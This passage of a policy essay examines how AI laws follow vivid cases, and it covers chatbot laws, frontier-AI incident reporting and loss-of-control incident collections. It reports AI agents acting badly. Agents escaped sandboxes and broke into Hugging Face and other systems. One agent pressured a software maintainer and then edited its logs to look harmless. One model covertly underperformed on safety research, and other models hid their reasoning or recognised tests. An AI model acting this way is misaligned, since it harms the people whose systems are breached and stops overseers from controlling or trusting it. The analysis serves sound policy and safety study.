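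Two older copyright disputes fit this pattern. Record companies sued the music-sharing service Napster within months of its launch in 1999, and a court order had effectively closed it by July 2001. Authors sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books, and Google had scanned more than 20 million by the time an appeals court ruled in its favor ten years later. These cases don't show that delay causes victory. Google showed readers only short extracts, while Napster's users copied whole songs, so Google might have won in 2006 as well.

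The downside of Schauer's advice therefore depends on what happens while courts wait. A few more years of cases may improve the rule if a practice is stable, but if companies are building an industry around the practice, waiting may settle the question in their favour. A narrow early ruling does not solve this problem, because everyone outside its scope can carry on as before.

### A four-part test

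These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any AI rule:

1. Did the rule follow a case? The order of events gives a first answer, and bill histories and hearing records may show whether legislators had the case in mind.
2. Does its scope copy the facts of the case, such as the victim's age or the type of product?
3. What similar harm does it miss?
4. What happened over the same period to harms that had no well-known case?

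A rule that followed a case can still be a good one, because the case may have been typical or may have drawn attention to a problem for which legislators then wrote a sensible general rule. The rule's scope is better evidence of distortion than its timing. A test should also include harms that legislators did not address, since a study of only the rules that passed would miss them. Even then, legislators may have neglected a harm for reasons unrelated to any case.

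### State laws on chatbots

Five states passed laws on chatbots in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. The count rises to seven if it includes Illinois and Nevada, which restricted AI therapy that year. Early in 2026, legislators in 27 states were considering 78 chatbot bills, and by the middle of the year about a dozen states had a chatbot law.

California's law clearly followed a case. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued over her son's death, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raines sued while the bill was before the legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. New York's governor also proposed rules on AI companions in January 2025, though the link to Garcia's case is less direct.

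The other states' laws do not all fit the pattern. Maine legislators were concerned about businesses that let customers think they were talking to a person. Utah's law on mental health chatbots grew out of work by the state's AI office. The lawsuits probably did more to prompt the wave of bills in 2026. In September 2025 Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified before a US Senate subcommittee, at the kind of hearing that Schauer and Zeckhauser describe.

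Garcia's son used a companion product, while Adam Raine used a general-purpose assistant. A law written to fit the first case could therefore fail to cover the second. The table compares which systems the five laws of 2025 cover.

| State | Systems covered | Is a general-purpose assistant included? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship | Probably |
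| New York | Systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Arguable, because the system must do all three |
| Maine | Chatbots that businesses use with consumers | Yes, but the main duty is to disclose that the chatbot is not human |
| New Hampshire | AI that encourages a child to do certain harmful things, including self-harm | Probably |
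| Utah | Chatbots that offer therapy or appear to | Usually not |

The important difference is that California's rule depends on what a system can do, while New York's depends on what its maker designed it to do. ChatGPT can keep up something like a friendship, whatever OpenAI intended. California exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for companionship as well as work. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designed an assistant and that some users chose to treat it as a companion.

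The duties follow the early cases more closely than California's definition does. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, though California requires these reminders only for users the company knows are children. These rules suit a teenager who spends whole evenings with a chatbot and may become suicidal.

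The two laws do less for the other people who have sued. An adult who develops delusions may never mention suicide, in which case the required procedure would not apply. Neither law specifies when a company should warn the police about a user who may attack others, which is the issue in the Tumbler Ridge suits. Neither would have done much for the Florida pastor who says he delayed medical care on ChatGPT's advice.

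Rules on harms with less famous victims had mixed results. In August 2025 Colorado legislators postponed their 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems from February to June 2026, but California regulators' rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. A well-known case did not guarantee that a bill would become law. On the day he signed the companion chatbot law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill to protect children from such products because he thought it might stop children from using chatbots at all. Cases seem to have influenced which bills legislators wrote more than which rules took effect.

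### The European Union's amendment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 placed duties on companies that make or use AI for high-risk purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and education. Most of those duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026.

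Lawmakers acted against fake nude images, which have identifiable victims, while protection against biased hiring software will take effect 16 months late. This contrast looks like strong evidence that rules follow vivid cases.

The ban does seem to have followed a case. Around the start of 2026, users of X got its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children, which caused an international outcry. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment, from November 2025, did not include a ban, and Members of the European Parliament and national governments added it after the scandal. The ban goes beyond the facts of the Grok case, covering dedicated apps as well as chatbots, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It does not cover the fake videos and voices that criminals use for fraud, which fall under other laws.

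Attention to nudification cannot have caused the postponement, however, because the Commission had proposed it in that same November document, several weeks before the Grok scandal.

Unfinished technical standards are a better explanation. The Act relies on European standards bodies to spell out what companies must do in practice, and they had missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a company making hiring software would have had to guess how much testing was enough. Industry pressure is another likely cause. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause.

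The Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers instead made those the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties will start, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. This suggests that the lack of standards was a real problem, and that lawmakers also gave weight to companies' convenience.

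The lack of a recent case may have made postponement easier, though this is hard to prove. A famous European example of automated discrimination was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relying partly on a risk-scoring system wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, and the Commission proposed the AI Act three months later. By 2026 the scandal was five years old, while the Grok images were recent. If public attention mattered, how recent a case was may have mattered as much as whether one existed.

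### Rules that had no victim

Laws on the most powerful models are the clearest evidence against the idea that AI rules simply follow cases. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener about catastrophes that such models might cause, although nobody could point to anyone hurt by one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. But he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

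Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage these risks. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed the companion chatbot law. The legislature had passed one law after a death and another based on forecasts in the same session. Researchers and advocacy groups kept catastrophic risk on the agenda, much as Garcia and her lawyers kept chatbots on it.

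Schauer warns that people who make rules without a real case may give too much weight to an imagined one. SB 53 shows some sign of this, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the scenarios that researchers had discussed most. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate mishaps with agents that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion of damage, but the definition would exclude them because each one is too small.

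New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar origins. Its sponsors relied on warnings about future models, and Hochul agreed to sign only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Because the two laws draw on the same set of ideas, they are not independent evidence that legislatures respond to forecasts.

In the European Union, a product rather than a victim prompted lawmakers to act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments had started to discuss adding some before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but its success made the question urgent. The final Act places additional duties on models that could pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold applies whatever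 the model is for, so it is not specific to chatbots. ChatGPT seems to have affected when lawmakers acted and how seriously they took the subject more than which models they covered.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is harder to classify. It came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An accord based on the facts of the breach would probably concentrate on how companies isolate models during tests. Internal teams and outside audits could address many other risks, so the breach may have influenced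 the accord's timing more than its content.

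## Judging whether risks from advanced autonomous systems are under-represented

Laws such as SB 53 show that legislators sometimes act on risks from autonomous systems before anyone gets hurt, but they may still give these risks too little or too much weight. About 6% of the database entries in Atherton's batch concerned agents and workflow software. To call that share too small, an analyst needs a standard for how large it should be. The main options are expert assessment, developers' disclosures and expected loss.

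### Choosing a yardstick

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, covers eight emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including loss of control. The experts were writing about risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, not deciding how to divide attention among all AI harms, so their list has no heading for well-documented harms such as biased hiring. The database's 6% for loss of control would be too small if all eight risks deserved equal attention, since each would then deserve 12.5%, but the experts did not claim that they do.

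The same assessment could also support the view that 6% is enough. The experts use "loss of control" only for situations with no clear path to regaining control, and they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause one. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so they could not consider the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The breach would not meet their definition anyway, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them. Inside Privacy notes that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely.

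Some researchers grade these events instead of setting a single threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by severity and persistence. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, puts three incidents from that summer at Level 2 of the institute's own scale. The number of cases will range from hundreds, if every deviation counts, to probably none, if only strict loss of control does.

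Developers' disclosures are good evidence that something happened but a poor guide to what share of harms each type accounts for, because each company decides which subjects to report on. OpenAI's disclosure page lists only misalignment because the company set it up for that purpose. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes a report Anthropic published in September 2026 about people who had bypassed its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development.

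Expected loss is the best of the three because it accounts for how bad a harm is and how often it happens. Its weakness is that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but calculating it requires people to state the probability they assume, so others can see where they disagree. Expert assessments can then supply a range of probabilities, and disclosures can show which kinds of failure already occur.

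### What an empty record proves

No autonomous AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but four years is too short a time to show that the risk is low.

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which four quiet years would have only a 5% chance of happening:

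(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

The empty record therefore rules out only a yearly probability above about 53%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 years without an incident.

The empty record also does little to settle disagreements about smaller probabilities. Someone might start out thinking that a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right. The chance of four years without an incident is 96% under the first and 99.96% under the second, so after four such years this person should put 49% on the higher risk and 51% on the lower one.

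The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although AI systems keep changing. If the yearly risk had started at 2% and doubled each year, there would still have been a 73% chance of four quiet years, and the risk in the fifth year would be 32%. Trout and colleagues warn insurers that a model based on past losses will always lag behind the systems in use because, by their estimate, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. The risk could also have fallen, since developers have made models more accurate and better aligned, but Trout and colleagues think reliability is improving more slowly than capability.

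Near misses provide some information that the four quiet years do not. If OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control during testing recurred every year, and 1 in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 0.8%. At 1 in 10 million, it would be about 1 in 125,000. The near misses show that the first step towards some catastrophes does happen, but anyone estimating the risk still has to guess how often the remaining steps would follow.

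For some purposes, it is right to give no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, and they treat the abstention as a finding. This rule is sensible for a monitoring report but less useful to a legislator, because leaving the law unchanged also implies a judgment about how large the risk is.

### Comparing common losses with a rare one

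Suppose, with invented figures, that everyday AI harms consist of 1,000 cases a year that cost $1 million each. Autonomous systems, meanwhile, have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected yearly costs are

1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion for the everyday harms, and

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion for the catastrophe.

The catastrophe accounts for 91% of the total expected harm, ten times as much as the other harms combined, but it would be missing from the record in 99 years of an average century. Even in the year it happened, it would be one of 1,001 entries.

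Under these assumptions, a 6% share for autonomous systems would be right if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were about 1 in 16,000.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist gave it a 12% chance by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting ordinary events, gave it about 2%. Spread evenly over the period, these come to roughly 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year. Both are well above 1 in 16,000, and the loss would be far more than $1 trillion, so either group's forecast would suggest that 6% is too small. But the question also covered people using AI as a weapon, and nobody has a record of successfully forecasting events like this one.

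The size of the loss is also uncertain. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. At a 1% yearly chance, the direct damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as the invented everyday harms. If lost output brought the total to $3 trillion, the expected cost would be $30 billion. Deciding which losses to count can therefore matter as much as a large disagreement about probability.

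The table shows how the verdict on the database's 6% depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Share that autonomous systems deserve | Verdict on 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment, with eight risks weighted equally | 12.5% | Too small |
| Expert assessment, counting only strict loss of control by current systems | Near 0% | Large enough |
| OpenAI's disclosure page | 100% | Far too small |
| Expected loss, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 | 91% | Far too small |
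| Expected loss, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Large enough |

### What companies and testers have found

Much of the evidence about autonomous systems comes from inside the companies that build them. Two discoveries at OpenAI, for example, give nobody an obvious reason to sue. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that another of its models had done worse work on some safety research without revealing it.

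The first public account of an incident can be badly incomplete. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then METR, an AI research institute, had investigated. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents had taken part over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A database entry written in July would have understated the number of agents several hundredfold.

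Other companies and testers have had similar trouble. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during a test in May 2026, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. At the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

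People have also used agents to carry out most of an attack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The organisations that lost data could in theory sue, but would have little hope of collecting damages from hackers linked to a foreign state.

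Businesses have suffered losses from agents that nobody was using to cause harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case in which a coding agent deleted a whole production system, including two and a half years of student work. In another, an agent inside Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less.

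Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that incompetence may explain the worst of these losses. An agent might have misunderstood its instructions or failed to foresee what a command would do. The business lost its data either way, and the cause doesn't change an estimate of present losses, but it does matter for forecasts. Better models should misunderstand less often, whereas a model that was hiding what it did might become more dangerous as it improved.

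### Collections of loss-of-control reports

Several groups have tried to collect such cases systematically. Shaffer Shane and colleagues drew their 698 incidents from about 3.4 million posts on X. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, and another scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, volunteers rejected an agent's contribution to a widely used piece of software, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the person responsible for the rejection.

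The same team's prototype led to the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July figure was a record, but OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach that month, and the news could have led people to post about failures they would otherwise have ignored.

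Bouke was stricter, accepting an incident only if a developer, a tester or a public body had reported on it directly. He found 22 between January 2025 and September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, for *The Agent Incident Registry*. They included only events with a working source and a supporting quotation, and had 487 records after merging 115 duplicates.

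| Collection | Source of the reports | Count | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Screenshots and shared chats on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 incidents | Tests, and failures that users kept private or did not notice |
| Loss of Control Observatory, as reported by Sina | A continuation of the same project | 1,664 incidents in 2026, up to the August report | Failures that nobody made public |
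| Bouke | Reports by developers, testers and public bodies | 22 incidents | Failures described only by users or the press |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source, 2022 to 2026 | 487 records | Failures that nobody disclosed |

The collections give very different pictures of where agents fail. In Bouke's, 21 of the 22 incidents happened in tests or training, and one happened after a customer had started using the product. Shaffer Shane and colleagues excluded incidents from tests and still found 698. Developers publish reports about their own tests, while customers post screenshots, so each collection contains incidents that the other mostly misses.

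The registry shows how the choice of sources can affect a finding. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. But a single security blog supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm, and without them the share rises to 31%. The share also rises with autonomy, from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. However, many of the records on less autonomous systems come from researchers who reported a flaw before it harmed anyone, which lowers the share for those systems. Kumar and colleagues say that their figures cannot measure the risk of using an agent.

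Even so, the collections support a fairly firm conclusion that databases built from news stories miss most ordinary agent failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of their cases. The OECD monitor logged their whole study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It also logged the observatory's July figures as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

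Counted as one entry, the study makes up about 0.01% of the 9,218 incidents that the monitor listed in mid-2026, but its 698 incidents would make up about 7% if they were counted separately. Some of them may also have their own entries, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The gap is probably much smaller when measured by damage, since most of the 698 incidents did little damage or damage that could be undone. Agent failures are therefore under-represented in these databases by number of events, but it is much less clear that they are under-represented by the damage they currently do.

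### The case for giving these risks a small share

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, as electricity's did, because businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new tool and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

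They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could show this. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it could happen. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a useful probability has to come from either similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that an AI catastrophe has neither. On this view, the tournament's 12% and 2% are feelings expressed as numbers, and multiplying them by a trillion dollars produces a figure that is no better supported.

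A related flaw of expected loss is that a large enough imagined loss can outweigh everything else. A 1 in a billion chance of losing $1 million trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, as much as all the everyday harms in the invented example. No government could sensibly set priorities that way, because anyone could win the argument by imagining a bigger disaster. This objection is strongest when the probability is tiny and no step towards the disaster has ever occurred. It is weaker for a risk such as a large cyberattack by agents, since agents have already broken into several companies.

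Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, agents had an open route to the internet from an environment their operators meant to isolate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this poor security that companies already know how to fix. Their critics could answer that some of the world's most capable AI companies did not fix it and sometimes took months to notice. The disagreement is therefore more about whether companies will put safeguards in place in time than about whether safeguards can work.

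Where these incidents happened is harder to fit with their view. Slow adoption by businesses protects the public from systems not yet in use, but not from a system that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

Risks from advanced autonomous systems may also rightly make up a small share of records and still deserve a larger share of attention in rules. Courts and incident databases deal mainly with things that have happened, so they are unlikely to contain much about catastrophes that have not. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour addressing such risks, through measures that would help under a wide range of assumptions, such as stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting. Someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 could support most of the same measures, but would probably want stricter ones as well.

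### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think advanced autonomous systems already get too much attention in public debate, which would make the 6% share in a database irrelevant. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation.

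Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

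This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators, reporters and grant-makers, who have limited time and money and must leave some issues out. Seeing a few headlines in a survey also differs from following the news for years. California's legislature passed both SB 53 and the companion chatbot law in one session, but one example cannot show that one issue never crowds out another.

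### Which chatbot doctrines would apply to agents

Legal rules developed for chatbots might protect people from harm by AI agents even if few agent cases reach a court. Some of those rules would apply to agents fairly well, but others would fail in the incidents that matter most.

Families who sue chatbot companies usually allege a defective design. In Megan Garcia's case, the distinction between a product's design and its ideas mattered. That distinction should cause less trouble for someone suing over an agent that deleted a database, because the deletion is an action and conveys no idea. The claimant may also find it easier to describe a safer design, such as one that asks for approval before deleting anything.

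Product liability generally applies to products a company has supplied to someone, and it usually does not cover purely financial losses. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal research only, and almost all of Bouke's other incidents also happened in tests or training. Victims of such incidents would probably have to prove negligence instead. A court that recognises design defects in agents would therefore help injured customers more than strangers whose systems an agent entered.

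A duty to test would need more adjustment. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o rests on the assumption that more testing would have made people safer. But testing an agent can itself cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Courts would have to require developers to test safely as well as thoroughly, for instance by checking that the test environment is isolated.

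A good test result would also be weaker evidence than it is for a car or a drug. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A developer relying on a good result might have to rule out that the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

Failure-to-warn arguments apply to agents as they do to chatbots when the injured party is a customer, but not when it is a stranger. OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong helped its defense in Mark Walters's defamation case. A supplier could similarly warn customers that an agent may delete files and advise them to keep backups, and a customer who ignored that advice would have a weaker claim. A company harmed by an agent it never used would not have seen the warning or agreed to any terms.

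The argument in the Tumbler Ridge suits may be more useful to strangers. The claimants say a company that learns of a serious danger must alert someone who can prevent the harm. If courts accept that, a developer that discovers its agent inside another organisation's systems might have to tell that organisation promptly.

Such a duty to warn would begin only once the developer knew of the incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it publicly after another 44 days, on 24 September. OpenAI may have told the Australian authorities before then. A duty to warn could have shortened only the delay between detection and disclosure.

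The duty to preserve evidence transfers most easily to agent cases, because it applies to any party that expects a lawsuit. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Agent cases may depend even more on such logs, because a hacked company has only the traces the agent left on the company's servers, while a bereaved family may find the conversations on a phone or computer.

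An intrusion that nobody has noticed cannot be expected to lead to a lawsuit. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, as Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally did in 2025, the records of the Australian incident would have been gone more than three weeks before anyone looked for them.

Surviving logs can also mislead a court. They often include the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide that reasoning. A judge should therefore give more weight to the actions recorded in the logs than to the agent's written reasons.

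## Correcting the records and the rules

A duty to keep logs does not help when nobody notices an intrusion, so the earliest corrections have to be made to the record before any dispute begins. Later corrections change what courts award and how judges and legislators write rules.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

Mandatory reporting could bring AI incidents into the record, as it already does for self-driving car crashes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, adds that incident reports can reveal harms regulators did not anticipate. According to the report, the cost should be fairly low, because companies have to report only when something goes wrong and regulators can ask for less detail about minor incidents.

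Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They set out seven choices that the designer of such a system has to make:

- the goal, such as learning from failures or enforcing rules;
- who reports, and to whom;
- which types of incident count;
- whether harm must have happened, or a near miss is enough;
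- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

The choices depend on one another. An agency that wants to punish companies needs their names and will get few admissions from them, while one that mainly wants to learn can promise anonymity. Mandatory reporting needs a clear threshold, because it is hard to fine a company for not reporting an incident when the threshold is vague. A voluntary channel can then collect reports of incidents below the threshold.

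*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template reporting form with fields for the system's level of autonomy and its connections to outside tools. An analyst could use those two answers to distinguish agents from chatbots, which is often impossible with a news report.

### What the law requires now

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has required frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The term covers four things:

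- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

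The reporting section that the California Legislature passed gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly may never have to report. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

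Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This could matter for incidents involving AI agents, because the victim sometimes finds out first, as Hugging Face did in July.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Its final text follows California's definition closely. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

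Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, Article 73 will probably apply to little before December 2027. Under both articles, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

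### One escape under each definition

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, which was meant to be isolated. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident under each law, and under three texts that never became law, assuming the agent did no damage before it was stopped.

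| Text | What must have happened | Does it cover the escape? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deception | The model deceived its developer to get round controls, showing a higher catastrophic risk | Only if the agent hid what it was doing and the risk was high enough |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | One of the listed serious harms | No |
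| EU AI Act, Article 73 | One of the listed harms, from a high-risk system | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and New York's original bill | The model acted without a user's request, or controls failed critically, showing a higher risk of critical harm | Probably |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 | Conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose its confidential data | Doubtful, unless the agent went after somebody else's system |

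The EU result is slightly less clear than it appears in the table. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and regulators might treat an escape as one. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Hundreds of agents took part in that break-in, so an escape that harmed nobody is unlikely to meet the threshold either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

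Proposals to widen the definition soon followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. In September, the Governor of California told officials to study a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Their recommendations include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Legislature would have to pass most of these changes.

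OpenAI's wording fits the case that prompted it too closely, as Schauer would predict. An agent that deleted a stranger's files without reading them might expose no confidential data, so the wording might not cover it. The definition in the vetoed bill, which legislators wrote before any such breach, would handle this case better.

### Too many reports, or none

A wider definition would bring in many more reports. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), a newsletter post by Michael Parekh, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If developers reported 20,000 of them and officials spent an hour on each, reading them would take ten people a year. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats filtering as part of a reporting system, along with tools that let agents file reports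 themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks.

One compromise is to require prompt reports of serious events and a quarterly count of the rest. The system is failing if officials close most reports unread, or if companies bury a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones.

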